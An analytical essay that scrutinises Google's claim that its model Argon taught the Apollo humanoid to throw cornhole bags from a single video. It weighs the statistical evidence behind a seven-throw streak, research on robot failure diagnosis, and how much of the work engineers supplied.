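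Google had a chance to fill these gaps on 10 November, when Parada announced its next action model for robots. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report on the announcement, gives many success rates but none for cornhole. Google tested the new model on more than 200 tasks, and some success rates were low, such as 40% for folding trousers and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Apollo 2 achieved 96% at moving car parts from bins to the right trays for Mercedes.

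These percentages were reported without the number of attempts, so it's hard to say how precise they are. But they at least account for failures, which a run of successes excludes by definition. 智东西 also reported that Argon can infer from video why a robot failed at a task, then test improvements in simulation and on the real machine. This is close to what Thakur said about cornhole, and it also comes without a figure for how often the inferred cause is right.

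### Seven out of seven, or the best seven

Suppose that Google had decided beforehand to make exactly seven throws and count the hits. If each throw goes in with probability p, independently of the others, all seven go in with probability p⁷. Statisticians often ask which values of p would make a perfect score so unlikely, below 5%, that they can rule those values out. Setting p⁷ = 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.65.

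Seven hits in seven throws give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 65% on the robot's success rate. That is good evidence against a success rate of 50%, but it is compatible with a robot that misses three throws in ten. To establish a rate above 80% with the same confidence, the robot would need 14 hits in a row. It would need 29 for 90% and 59 for 95%.

The accuracy needed for a 65% success rate depends on whether success means a bag in the hole or just one on the board. For 65% of bags to go in the hole, the standard deviation must be about five centimetres, assuming the landing places scatter equally in all directions around the hole's centre. For 65% to land on a standard board, which is 61 centimetres wide and 122 long, a standard deviation of about 30 centimetres is enough if the robot aims for the middle.

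The seven throws probably weren't a test of this kind. Apollo had already made some real throws, and someone had to decide when to stop or which stretch to show. If Google picked the best stretch of a longer session, we need the chance that a run of seven appears anywhere in n throws. Call it P(n). It is zero for n below seven, P(7) = p⁷, and after that

P(n) = P(n−1) + [1 − P(n−8)](1 − p)p⁷.

The added term is the chance that the first run of seven ends on throw n. This requires the last seven throws to be hits, the throw before them to be a miss, and the n−8 throws before that to contain no run of seven.

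| Success rate per throw | 7 throws | 10 throws | 30 throws | 100 throws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 2% | 10% | 32% |
| 70% | 8% | 16% | 55% | 95% |
| 90% | 48% | 62% | 99% | almost 100% |

A robot that hits 70% of the time therefore has a better than even chance of hitting seven in a row somewhere in 30 throws. The lower bound on the success rate also falls as the session gets longer. If we know only that a run of seven occurred, the bound is about 58% for ten throws, 45% for 30 and 36% for 100.

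Di Palo's remark would help Google if "a few" meant three throws and the seven hits came right after them, because the run would then make up most of a ten-throw session. But he didn't say that the seven followed directly, or that there was only one session.

All of these figures depend on the throws being independent and having the same success rate. But throws in one session share conditions, such as the state of the rubber on the fingers and how someone packed the bag into the hand. The juggling robot's throws could work well one day and fail the next for no obvious reason. Seven hits on one afternoon are therefore better evidence about that afternoon than about the robot in general, and more throws that afternoon wouldn't entirely fix this. Ten sessions of seven throws on different days would be more informative than one session of 70.

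Companies also choose which skills to show. Suppose a laboratory tries ten different games, its robot succeeds at each half the time, and it makes 30 attempts per game. The chance of seven successes in a row in at least one game is about 63%. The laboratory could then release an honest, unedited video of its best game, and viewers would overestimate the robot. There is no evidence that Google tried other games and dropped them. But outsiders can't tell from a demonstration, so researchers who want to avoid this problem fix the tasks and the number of attempts in advance.

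### Could an uncorrected robot have done it?

In Google's defence, a bad thrower would need a very long filming session to produce a run of seven. If p is the chance of hitting on each throw, the first run of seven takes an average of (p⁻⁷ − 1)/(1 − p) throws. That is 37 throws for a robot that hits 70% of the time, 254 at 50%, and about 6,500 at 30%. At one throw a minute, which allows time to fetch the bag, the 50% robot would need a little over four hours and the 30% robot four and a half days without a break.

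Apollo was probably a fairly good thrower by the time it made seven in a row. It is harder to tell whether correction made it one. In *Learning to Throw Objects Safely in Multi-Obstacle Environments*, one policy went straight from simulation to the real robot and succeeded 14 times out of 20 (70%). That was a different robot and task, but it makes it quite possible for a robot to reach 70% without a correction loop, and at that rate it would often make seven in a row within an hour.

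The size of the first misses would largely show whether seven in a row could have happened by luck, without any correction. Assume, as in the earlier examples, that the throws are perfectly straight, the hole is 7.5 centimetres in radius, and the distance has a random scatter of five centimetres. With no steady error, about 87% of throws go in. With a steady error of five centimetres, about 69% still go in, and the chance of seven in a row somewhere in 30 throws is about 50%. With a steady error of 15 centimetres, only about 7% go in, and the chance of such a run is less than one in a million.

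If Apollo's first throws landed 15 centimetres short, somebody or something must have corrected them, but if they landed only five centimetres short, luck is a good explanation of the seven hits. We can't tell how short they landed from the reported shift in the release point, because the effect of that shift depends so much on the launch angle.

Knowing the order of hits and misses might not help much. Suppose the session consisted of three misses and then seven hits. If Apollo wasn't improving and every order was equally likely, all three misses would come first only once in 120 times. But the orders weren't equally likely if Google stopped as soon as it had seven hits in a row, because the session would then end with seven hits whether or not the robot had improved.

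Distances are better because they show how large each miss was. If Apollo's error wasn't changing, four measured misses would each be smaller than the last only one time in 24. So Google could support Thakur's claim with a few distances measured with a tape measure.

An even better test would be to go back to the original settings after the corrections and throw again. Suppose three of seven throws hit with the old release point and all seven hit with the new one. If the change made no difference, a split that favourable to the new setting would occur about 3.5% of the time. With four hits from the old setting, the figure rises to about 10%, and more throws would be desirable. This comparison also guards against crediting a correction that did nothing. The throw after an unusually bad one tends to be better even if nobody changes anything, so a correction made between the two can seem to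 have worked.

Leaving aside any undisclosed help from people, a single genuine run is enough to show that a humanoid working with a general model can put seven bags in a row into a hole. Few people would have taken that for granted a couple of years ago. But Thakur's claim was about how the robot came to do it, and showing that it's possible isn't enough to support that claim.

Showing that a robot can do a task also doesn't show that it does the task reliably enough to be useful. 智东西 quoted an internet user who pointed out that on an assembly line, the 4% of car parts that Apollo 2 gets wrong are the ones that matter. A robot that succeeds 96% of the time would get seven successes in a row about three times in four, so it would look perfect in most short videos.

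Outsiders can check part of the result. According to 何, developers and businesses have had access to Argon since 13 October, so a university group with a camera and a cheap robot arm could give the model a video of someone throwing and record how the robot's throws turn out. A failure wouldn't refute Google's result, because the group would be using a different robot and its own harness. A success would be the first evidence for the method from outside the company selling the model, provided the group reported every throw.

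### Hours instead of weeks

Google's approach may well replace weeks of building simulations by hand with hours of learning, as reported. Writing a simulation is mostly programming, which general models now do quickly, and Antipov described automating that work as the new part of the approach. But without comparative data from Google on cost or speed, nobody outside the company can tell how large the saving is.

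Google's comparison of hours with weeks of manual work depends on what each figure includes. "Hours" could mean the time from the video to the seventh hit, or only the time Argon spent writing and running the simulation. It presumably excludes the earlier work of connecting a model to Apollo, calibrating the cameras and describing the robot's body in software. Antipov noted that the single video did not replace Gemini's own training or the robot's software. If the weeks of manual work include some of that preparation, they cover more of the job than the hours do.

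Cornhole is also an easy test of the claim. The board is a flat panel with a round hole, which an engineer with a working model of Apollo could probably add to a simulator in an afternoon. The bag is harder to model, but it isn't clear that Argon simulated one. A bigger saving is more plausible in a cluttered kitchen, where engineers would have to model hinges, drawers and dozens of objects. Antipov suggested warehouses and production lines, where conditions keep changing and engineers would otherwise have to keep rebuilding the simulation.

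The model is probably not the main cost. 何 gave Argon's introductory price as $2 per million input tokens (the chunks of text or image that a model processes) and $10 per million output tokens, and both prices are due to double later. Google hasn't said how many tokens the cornhole work used. If it took ten million in and one million out, the bill would be $30 at first and $60 after the increase. An engineer's day costs far more than that, and a day with a humanoid robot surely does too. Any real saving would therefore come from needing fewer hours of people's and robots' time, and Google would have to count those hours to show a saving.

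Apollo's work for Mercedes took longer. According to 智东西, Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that performance improved markedly after "just a few weeks" of further training and dropped only slightly on the real production line. The training was meant to produce a policy that handled car parts reliably, and Google reported a success rate at the end. Nobody has reported whether Argon's method could reach 96% at cornhole, or how long that would take.

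## Did reasoning do the correcting, or would a simple rule have been enough?

Robots were correcting their own throws in the 1980s. *Task-Level Robot Learning* (Aboaf, 1988) describes an arm at MIT that catapulted a small rubber ball at a target 5.75 metres away. The ball sat in a hole at the end of the arm and flew out as the arm slowed down, so the arm had no fingers that could open late. A camera filmed the ball hitting the target plate, and a person measured where it landed from the video.

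The first throw missed by 28 centimetres. Aboaf's program moved its aim by the same distance in the opposite direction and threw again:

new aim = old aim − miss.

The second throw missed by 22 centimetres. The eighth hit the target, with the program aiming almost a metre short of it. Progress was slow because moving the aim by ten centimetres moved the ball by only about three, so each correction left 69% of the miss. At that rate, a miss of 28 centimetres shrinks to about two by the eighth throw, and the real throws closely matched this prediction.

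Another version needed only five throws. It adjusted how long the swing lasted by drawing a straight line through the last two results, which takes only simple arithmetic. A swing of 138 milliseconds had missed by 28 centimetres and one of 143 milliseconds by 22, so the line reached a miss of zero at about 160 milliseconds.

Neither version identifies what went wrong. Aboaf listed many possible causes, including air resistance, a badly measured target and errors in the release, but the program did nothing to distinguish among them. On the successful throw, the arm still didn't follow its planned movement, but the shifted aim made up for the error.

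*TossingBot* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes a more capable robot that picked objects out of a cluttered bin and threw them into boxes beyond its reach. The robot calculated a release speed v̂ from the equations of free flight, and a neural network added a correction δ to give the final speed, v = v̂ + δ. The researchers fixed the launch angle at 45 degrees, along with the release height and its distance from the robot's base, so only the speed could be adjusted. The network learned its corrections by trial and error from where the objects landed. The robot reached 85% throwing accuracy at more than 600 grasps an hour.

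TossingBot could also adjust its throw for how it was holding an object. A screwdriver gripped by its shaft swings forward during the throw and leaves faster than one gripped by its handle. The network used a camera image to produce a separate correction for each possible grasp. Zeng and colleagues found that it had learned to group objects by shape and physical properties, although they had trained it only to throw accurately.

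A shrinking error is therefore not evidence of reasoning. Apart from the reasoning, everything Rohan Thakur claimed about Apollo would also be true of Aboaf's robot, although a person had to read that robot's misses from the video.

### What reasoning could add

Aboaf's rule could be simple because Aboaf had already made the difficult decisions. He had fixed the launch angle, chosen to adjust the aim, and worked out which way to adjust it. The case for Argon's reasoning depends mainly on the possibility that a general model can make those decisions itself.

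If a bag lands 30 centimetres short, the robot may have mistimed the release, let the bag slip in its fingers, or misjudged the board's position. The first problem calls for a change of timing, the second for a different grip, and the third for a new measurement. A model that can use the video to tell which one happened can choose the right response without anyone writing a rule for each case.

The right response to a one-off slip is often to change nothing. Someone who saw the bag slide out of the fingers would disregard that throw. But under Aboaf's rule, the robot would aim 30 centimetres further, and the next bag would probably overshoot.

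A general model could also recognise failures that whoever wrote the rule didn't foresee. If the bag catches on a finger and drops at the robot's feet, a rule like Aboaf's moves the aim nearly four metres further away. An engineer can add special cases for a caught bag or a board that someone has kicked, but can't anticipate every failure. A model that already knows what bags, hands and boards are might handle one that the engineer missed.

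Knowledge of physics might also reduce the number of throws needed. A numerical method has to test each setting to find its effect, which is slow if there are eight settings and a person has to fetch the bag after every throw. A model using the range formula could work out in advance that changing the launch angle barely affects distance near 45 degrees, and adjust the speed instead.

General models recover from some of their mistakes with robots. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) examined individual actions by models that controlled robots directly. Attempts with one or two local failures still succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for attempts without any. But a model can sometimes recover without diagnosing the failure. If a gripper closes on air, for example, trying again may work no matter why the first try failed.

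The cornhole corrections, as Google described them, needed little reasoning. The board apparently stayed where it was, and one setting, the release point, moved by a few centimetres until the bags went in. Aboaf's rule could have done that if someone had chosen the setting and got the direction right. Reasoning would have mattered most at the first miss, when something or someone had to decide which setting to change.

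Both accounts could also be true. Argon writes code, so it could have reasoned about the first miss, written a short correction program, and used it for the remaining throws.

### A language model in place of the rule

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Arizona State University had already used a language model to make corrections like these without video (Ben Amor, Graesser and colleagues, 2025, *SAS-Prompt*). Their table-tennis robot had eight motors. An ordinary controller swung the paddle, and the language model chose eight numbers that scaled the motors' speeds. After each hit, the model received a table of the paddle and ball positions over time. The researchers prompted it to summarise all the earlier hits, pick those closest to the goal, analyse what each number did, and propose a new set.

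In one test on the real robot, the model was told to hit the ball as far right as possible. It started with records of 24 hits that had all landed in a narrow area on the left of the table. By the 14th round, the robot was reliably hitting the far right side.

The researchers also ran 20 simulated experiments of 30 rounds each for three different goals. The average distance from the goal fell from 68 centimetres to 23 for the right side of the table, from 104 to 27 for the far edge, and from 128 to 34 for the left corner. These are large improvements, but even 23 centimetres from the middle of the hole is too far for a cornhole bag to go in.

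In the more revealing experiment, which involved no robot, Ben Amor and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much older model than Argon, to find the lowest point of a mathematical function. For 100 steps, the model proposed an input, received the function's value there, and then proposed another. The researchers compared it with four standard methods on two functions, each with a two-input and an eight-input version, and ran every method 50 times. The language model had the best average result in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the eight-input version of Rastrigin's function, a method called Adam did better, averaging 269 against the model's 341 (lower is better).

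Errors on these functions have no physical cause, such as a late release or a misplaced board, so the model had nothing to diagnose. It did well by following the trend in the numbers. This makes Thakur's claim harder to establish. Even if Google showed that Argon itself chose every change to the release point, Argon might have been treating the misses as numbers to bring towards zero, without diagnosing their cause.

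Ben Amor and colleagues made this comparison only on the test functions, so it doesn't show whether the language model was better than an ordinary optimiser at table tennis. The model also had trouble with some simpler steps. When the researchers asked it to pick which of 100 earlier hits best matched an instruction, its first choice was correct 39% of the time.

### How well can models diagnose a failure from video?

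Researchers usually separate detection, which is deciding whether an attempt failed, from diagnosis, which is deciding why. Thakur's claim needs both.

In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) trained an early model to detect robot failures. They took successful simulated demonstrations of 79 tasks and altered them to fail in seven ways, for instance by loosening the grip or turning the gripper to the wrong angle, which produced about 49,000 training examples. The model saw a grid of still images from key moments instead of continuous video. It beat the next-best model, GPT-4o, by 10.3% across several measures. The seven kinds of failure include a slipping grip but not a throw released a moment too late.

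A fixed list is a serious limitation for a robot that may fail in unlisted ways. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, trained a model called ARMOR to explain failures in free-form text. ARMOR produces a verdict and an explanation, then revises both over several rounds, using the video and its previous answer as input. It runs this process several times in parallel and keeps the answer with the highest confidence.

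Qi and colleagues tested ARMOR on four collections of recordings. Its verdicts on whether an attempt had failed were correct 73% to 99% of the time, and were less accurate on recordings from real warehouses. Its explanations scored between 0.50 and 0.72 when a language model compared them with the reference explanations. Claude 3.7, a general model that received no examples, gave correct verdicts 42% to 59% of the time, and its explanations scored between 0.21 and 0.49.

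Other tests suggest that models are particularly weak at identifying when a failure happened. In *LabRobFail* (2026), which covers robots in chemistry laboratories, four openly available models named the right type of failure in 31% to 42% of cases but correctly identified when it happened in only 6% to 14%.

Most of these general models are small or old, and Argon is probably much better. But newer models still make many mistakes in detecting failures, the easier half of the job. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources and tested 13 models on whether they could tell if each attempt had succeeded. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5, so roughly one in four of its verdicts was wrong. Five of the models were built to detect robot failures, and all five did worse than every general model except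 the smallest. AHA and ARMOR weren't among those five, but the result is a reason for caution about high scores from only a few collections of recordings.

The models' performance depended more on what they had to see than on the robot or task. Their verdicts were nearly perfect when an object's visible movement showed whether the task had succeeded, but close to guessing when success depended on whether two things were touching. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact.

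For cornhole, this suggests that a model should be good at detecting that the bag missed. It will probably be much worse at detecting that the bag slipped in the robot's fingers, which is when a diagnosis would be most useful.

Navasardyan and colleagues also found that the models wrote longer reasoning when their verdict was wrong, so a long, careful-looking diagnosis isn't evidence of a correct one. Cropping the picture to the part that decided the outcome improved the best model by about two points, so whoever sets up the camera and the crop can also contribute to the diagnosis.

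Google's own figures show that Gemini Robotics ER 2, its reasoning model for robots, can be imprecise about timing. Hansen and Xu reported that it placed a video frame in the right fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. On tests of finding the exact frame in which something happened, it was 91.3% accurate and was off by an average of 0.96 seconds.

An error of about a second may be acceptable for deciding when to stop pouring coffee, but the bag's flight lasts only 0.7 to 0.9 seconds in the four-metre throws worked out earlier, and releasing it a few hundredths of a second early or late can ruin a throw. Hansen and Xu wrote that ER 2 competes closely with much larger models on this test, so size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. If Argon found a timing fault in the cornhole footage, it probably inferred the fault from the shape of the bag's flight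 or from joint readings, rather than by spotting the frame in which the hand opened.

### What Argon's 87% on ERQA measures

Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, which Rao described as the highest score of any frontier model. A model that failed such questions would be unlikely to diagnose a throw correctly, so the score is some evidence for Thakur's claim.

But diagnosing a throw requires several things that answering a question about an image doesn't: the model has to compare one throw with the next, estimate lengths to within a few centimetres, decide how much to change a setting, and find out from the next throw whether it was right. ERQA also provides a list of possible answers, one of which is correct, while a model diagnosing a miss gets no list of possible reasons.

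Argon scored much lower on a test of robot control. In *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026), six general models operated a simulated arm in ten tasks, such as putting a pot on a stove or a mug in a microwave. The models received two small pictures and the arm's position, and chose one movement at a time without any ready-made skills. Argon succeeded in 43% of attempts, one percentage point behind the leader, GPT-6 Astra.

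The difference between 87% and 43% means that we can't infer from the ERQA score how often Argon's corrections would work on a robot. ERQA may still be a good test, because a long task gives many chances to fail. If a task has six steps and each goes right 87% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only 43% of the time. (ERQA's questions aren't steps in these tasks, so the exact match is a coincidence.)

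Part of the difficulty may be locating things precisely. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) tested how well models could find the same physical feature in pictures from different cameras. The best model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed 31.5% of the time. A robot would need the same ability to find the top of a bag's flight by combining the view from its head with a second view from the side.

### Can the robot's own explanation settle it?

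Even if Argon wrote the four-step description itself, a model's explanation of what it did can be wrong in ways a reader can't see.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, tested this by planting faults in a simulation of two robot arms opening a locked door, one turning a key while the other pushed. They had a script introduce at most one fault in each of 758 attempts, and they identified the cause of every failure from the recorded movements. They showed a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, two pictures from each attempt and asked whether a particular hand had been late.

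The model's answers depended heavily on how Bonin and colleagues worded the question. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored from 0.47 to 0.98 for one hand and from 0.37 to 0.97 for the other. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it answered, and the classifier identified the late hand with scores above 0.98. So the model's internal activity contained the right diagnosis even when its answers were no better than guessing.

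Qwen3-VL 8B is far smaller than Argon, and a larger model's answers may match its internal state more reliably. But the result shows that the two can differ, so a wrong explanation doesn't prove that a model failed to diagnose the fault. A right explanation may also depend partly on how the question happened to be worded.

Explanations can also change while the video stays the same. In one example from Qi and colleagues, a robot damaged a book. ARMOR first attributed the failure to the arm striking something, and two rounds later to the book's cover coming off. In another example, ARMOR first said that a robot had failed to pick up a hockey stick because the gripper was off to one side. In the next round it said that the robot had succeeded, and the reason it gave was that the gripper had failed to close. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own. If a company published only the last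 one, readers wouldn't know how much the explanation had changed.

In the table-tennis work, the prompt didn't tell the model what the letters *a* to *h* stood for. In the first round, the model explained that it was lowering *e* and *g* slightly, possibly to control forward momentum. That explanation was a guess about unlabelled numbers, though it sounded like physics. By the 14th round, the model had concluded that raising *g* was the most consistent way to move the ball to the right, which had been the goal from the start. The robot improved despite the early guess, so a successful series of corrections doesn't show that the explanations along the way were true.

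An explanation is much better evidence of reasoning if the model gives it before the next throw and includes a prediction that could fail. Suppose Argon had written, after a miss, that the hand was opening too early and that a later release would raise the peak of the bag's flight by ten centimetres. If the hand then released later and the bag peaked ten centimetres higher, it would be hard to attribute the match to chance or fluent writing.

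Google may have records of this kind. Espinola and colleagues required each model to write a note with every movement, stating what it saw and why it chose that movement. After a failed attempt, they also asked the model what it wished it had known at the start. Researchers can compare such notes with the robot's recorded motion. If the cornhole harness required similar notes from Argon, publishing them beside the measured landings would be far more informative than a description written afterwards.

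### Tests that would separate reasoning from a rule

Google could run several useful tests with the equipment it already has.

The simplest test would be to hide the video in half of the sessions and give Argon only a line of text, such as "39 centimetres short, four centimetres left". If Argon needed the same number of throws either way, it was using the video only to measure the miss. If it needed fewer with the video, it was getting something else from the footage as well.

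A stronger test is to plant a fault without telling Argon. The faults should all produce the same miss, so that the landing place doesn't give away the answer. For the four-metre throw used earlier, with a launch angle of 30 degrees and a 70-centimetre arm, these three would work:

| Planted fault | Where the bag lands | Top of the flight | Right repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 5% too slow | 39 cm short | 6 cm too low | Raise the speed |
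| Hand opens 6 milliseconds early | 39 cm short | 14 cm too low | Open the hand later |
| Board's distance read 39 cm too short | 39 cm short | As planned | Measure the board again |

A rule that uses only the miss makes the same correction in all three cases. A side camera could easily measure an eight-centimetre difference in height, so a model that watched the flight would have enough information to tell the cases apart. If Google chose one of the three faults at random for each of 12 sessions, Argon would have only about a 2% chance of guessing the right one at least eight times.

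The first correction after a planted fault is the one to score, because a crude method can catch up quickly. Bonin and colleagues replayed 386 failed attempts at a door task with different repairs. A method that picked a single cause and repaired it succeeded in 211 within two tries. Another method checked only whether the two hands had acted at the same time, tried the matching repair, and made both repairs if that failed. It succeeded in 297 within two tries, as many as a method that was given the true cause. On the first try, however, the method given the true cause succeeded in 289, while the one that checked only the hands' timing succeeded in 200.

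Some faults don't show up in the video or on any other sensor. Bonin and colleagues showed that when the hand with the key was late, no passive measurement could reveal whether the other hand had also pushed too weakly. The correct diagnosis is then that the cause is uncertain, and a fair test should give a model credit for that answer.

Moving the board after the corrections, as suggested earlier, would show whether they addressed the cause of the misses. But if the cause was a slow arm, a numerical program that happened to adjust the speed would also pass this test, so passing doesn't show how the robot arrived at the correction.

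Google could also run an ordinary optimiser with the same robot, camera measurements and adjustable settings, and compare how many throws each approach needs before the bags go in. With only the release point to adjust, reasoning may offer almost no advantage. If the landing place changes in proportion to the setting, Aboaf's straight-line method uses one throw to measure the miss and a second to measure the effect of a change, and the third should be close, so reasoning could save about one throw. The comparison would be more informative with several settings and a planted fault, because the optimiser would have to use throws to find out what each setting does.

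Finally, Google could edit the written diagnosis before Argon chooses its next setting. Suppose Argon writes that the hand opened too early, and an engineer changes this to "the arm was too slow". If Argon then raises the speed, the written diagnosis is guiding the correction, but if it still delays the release by the same few centimetres, something else is guiding it.

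## Which parts did the model do, and which did researchers supply?

How much credit Argon deserves depends on what people had prepared. If an engineer had already written a throwing command with an adjustable release point, for example, Argon wouldn't have needed to work out which setting to change. Editing Argon's diagnosis would show whether the diagnosis guided the corrections, but not how much was left for Argon to diagnose.

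The table splits the cornhole work into parts. A part is "stated" if Antipov, 何 or Norman Di Palo attributed it to Argon or to people, "inferred" if none of them did but one answer is much more likely than the others, and "undisclosed" if their accounts leave the answer open.

| Part of the task | Who did it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cornhole as the goal | Researchers | Stated to be human |
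| Designing the route from video to simulation to robot | Researchers | Stated to be human |
| Supplying the video | Researchers | Stated to be human |
| Mapping the person's swing onto Apollo | Argon | Stated to be the model's |
| Writing the simulation | Argon | Stated to be the model's |
| Balance and motor control | Existing control software | Inferred |
| Camera calibration | Engineers, beforehand | Inferred |
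| Safety limits | Engineers | Inferred |
| Observing each throw | Argon | Stated to be the model's |
| Judging whether a throw counted | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| Choosing corrections | Argon | Stated to be the model's |
| Resets | A person | Inferred |
| Deciding when to stop | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| Selecting the footage | Google staff | Inferred |

The first two rows come from 何, who wrote that Google DeepMind's robotics researchers developed the method and used cornhole as an example. According to 何, Argon did almost everything between the video and the last throw. Antipov likewise wrote that the model produced the simulation's code independently. Neither described what the engineers did while the model worked.

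Engineers probably calibrated the cameras well before the cornhole work began, because a robot needs calibrated cameras for nearly everything it does. Argon could have run a calibration program itself, but neither report mentions one. Neither report mentions a machine for fetching the bags either, so a person most likely fetched them for each reset.

Who judged each throw affects who was running the loop, even in a game where success seems easy to judge. If Argon looked at the picture, decided that the bag had missed and went on to the next throw, it ran the loop itself. If an engineer typed "missed, try again" after each attempt, that engineer was part of the loop even without suggesting a correction.

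### "All we gave it was a video"

That is how Di Palo described the team's contribution, and in one important respect it is probably fair. To teach a robot a new task, engineers usually either record demonstrations by steering the robot through it or build a simulation and write a reward function, a formula that scores each attempt. Even fast methods need some data. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a small Google model that could adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Argon reportedly started from one recording of a person. If nobody added robot recordings, a reward function or a hand-built simulation, Google avoided most of the usual preparation for a new task.

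Di Palo's sentence can't be a complete list of what Argon had to work with, though. A video of someone throwing bags doesn't include a request for Apollo to do the same, so Argon must have received some instruction. It also needed a way to get pictures from the robot and send movements back. As Antipov noted, it still depended on its own training and the robot's software.

Argon's knowledge of projectiles, simulators and human arms came from its training. The web has plenty of cornhole videos, so Argon had probably learned something about the game before anyone showed it this one. Apptronik was collecting data for Google DeepMind's humanoid work in Austin, so recordings of Apollo existed, but it isn't known whether the training data included them.

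Argon may also have started from an existing description of Apollo's body. MuJoCo Menagerie, Google DeepMind's public collection of robot models for the MuJoCo simulator, already contained an earlier version of Apollo, with the lengths, weights and joint limits filled in. Using it would have been sensible, but Argon would then have done less of the work than "wrote the simulation" suggests.

Di Palo had good reason to take much of this for granted. Parada's list of contributors to Gemini Robotics 2, the family of robot models that Google released in July, includes both Di Palo and Kanishka Rao, who wrote the developer post on Argon. (It also includes a Rohan Thakker, who may be the engineer other accounts call Rohan Thakur.) One of those models was already controlling Apollo 2. To someone who had worked on that project, the robot's cameras and control software were ordinary lab equipment,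 and the video was the only new thing anyone had to supply.

### The controller beneath the model

A humanoid needs software to keep it upright while it throws. In the four-metre throw from the earlier examples, the hand reaches 6.7 metres a second. Suppose the arm weighs four kilograms and the whole robot 70, the shoulders are 1.4 metres above the floor, and the arm gets up to speed in a third of a second. The reaction to the swing then moves the point where the robot's weight rests about five centimetres towards its heels. That is probably much of the distance between ankle and heel, and a robot that didn't compensate could rock far enough to spoil the throw.

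General models usually take seconds to reply, so Argon can't have responded to a push that was over in a third of a second. A controller running hundreds of times a second has to do that. It reads the joint sensors, compares them with the planned movement and adjusts the motors, while also keeping the robot's weight over its feet. (If Apollo was attached to a stand, balance would have been easier, but the arm would still have needed such a controller.)

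The Gemini Robotics 2 action model may have controlled the robot's movements. According to Parada, it could already take an instruction about putting a watering can in a bin, walk Apollo 2 to a table, pick up the can and carry it a few steps to a shelf. A separate reasoning model, ER 2, planned longer jobs and left the movements to the action model. Hansen and Xu explained that developers building an agent around ER 2 can declare which low-level controls are available to it. Google could have replaced ER 2 with Argon and left the lower-level system unchanged.

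But Parada also admitted that the company's robots still had to get faster, and cornhole needs a fast arm. An action model also takes its instructions in words, and might not respond precisely if asked to let go two centimetres later. More likely, the setup was simpler, and Argon wrote a program that listed the joint angles for the whole swing, which conventional control software then followed. Antipov wrote that developers could now hand over much of the control code to a general model, so Argon may also have written some of the software that connected its program to the motors.

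Boston Dynamics described a similar division in its work with Spot and an older Google model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It compared the model to a person driving Spot with a tablet. That person moves the robot close to an object and marks it on the screen, and Spot works out how to pick it up. Spot's existing software handled the walking, navigation and gripping.

Throwing a bag takes much more precision than picking up a shoe, where it hardly matters if the gripper closes a centimetre to the left. Argon's corrections couldn't remove the scatter between throws. If seven bags in a row went through a 15-centimetre hole, then Apollo's arm, hand and controller were repeating the swing very closely, and whoever built them deserves a good share of the credit for the run.

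Engineers almost certainly set the limits on the robot's speed and force, and decided where people could stand. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, limits an arm to 25 centimetres a second while a person within its reach is programming it by hand. The hand in the example moves about 27 times faster. Parada wrote that ER 2 can call safety functions and stop a robot when somebody comes too close, but it isn't known whether Argon had anything similar for cornhole.

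### What Google's published prompts contain

Rao published what the post calls "representative prompts" for several of Argon's robot tasks. These prompts are the best available evidence of how much help Google's engineers normally give the model.

The prompt for Spot is only three sentences long. It gives the rough positions of two drink cans, one behind the robot and one on a table to its left, and names a skill for Argon to use, "spot-mobile-manipulation". It also says that the front right foot should press the pedal, and requires two checking agents, one for the foot and one for the hand, to verify the alignment before Spot lets go of a can.

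In software for AI agents, a skill is usually a folder of instructions and programs that the model loads when it needs them. If Spot's skill was such a folder, it held most of the help, and the prompt doesn't show what was in it. The folder might have contained a plain list of Spot's standard commands or a detailed procedure for picking up cans, and Argon might even have written some of it in an earlier session. A short prompt therefore isn't evidence that people supplied little.

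The mug-and-napkin prompt is more informative because Google printed the commands in full. Besides the grid and crosshair described earlier, Argon's picture has a green line showing which way the object is lying, with the angle in degrees. Some other program had apparently already found and measured the object. One command converts a point in the picture into a position on the table. Another lowers whatever the gripper is holding until it touches something, and the thresholds for detecting contact are already filled in.

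The engineers also laid out the order of work. For a coarse attempt, Argon should look, grasp, place and then declare itself done. For a more careful one, it should first hover four centimetres above the table and check that the jaws are on either side of the target. It has to write a short thought before every command, and also a plan on the first turn. If the cornhole harness had the same rule, Google has notes written before each throw that could help test Thakur's claim.

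Even the sample values in the prompt may have helped. Two of the commands use the same point on the table, at heights of 1.5 and 7.5 centimetres, which would suit standing a mug on the table and then dropping a napkin into it from above. The numbers could be arbitrary, but if they came from the real scene, the prompt contained part of the solution.

In the mug task, Argon still had to recognise a mug on its side, choose where and at what angle to grip it, and notice when a grasp had failed.

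For the Scrabble task, in which Argon directed a video-generating model, Google's prompt is mostly advice to ask for one simple movement at a time, keep idle hands out of the camera's view, and state which areas become empty after a tile moves. Advice that specific usually comes from watching earlier attempts go wrong.

Boston Dynamics reported that its engineers wrote a paragraph of guidance for the command that takes a picture. They told the model to start with the gripper camera, because its view was the most informative, and warned that the front cameras were too low to show what was on a raised surface. They found that small changes in wording noticeably improved the results.

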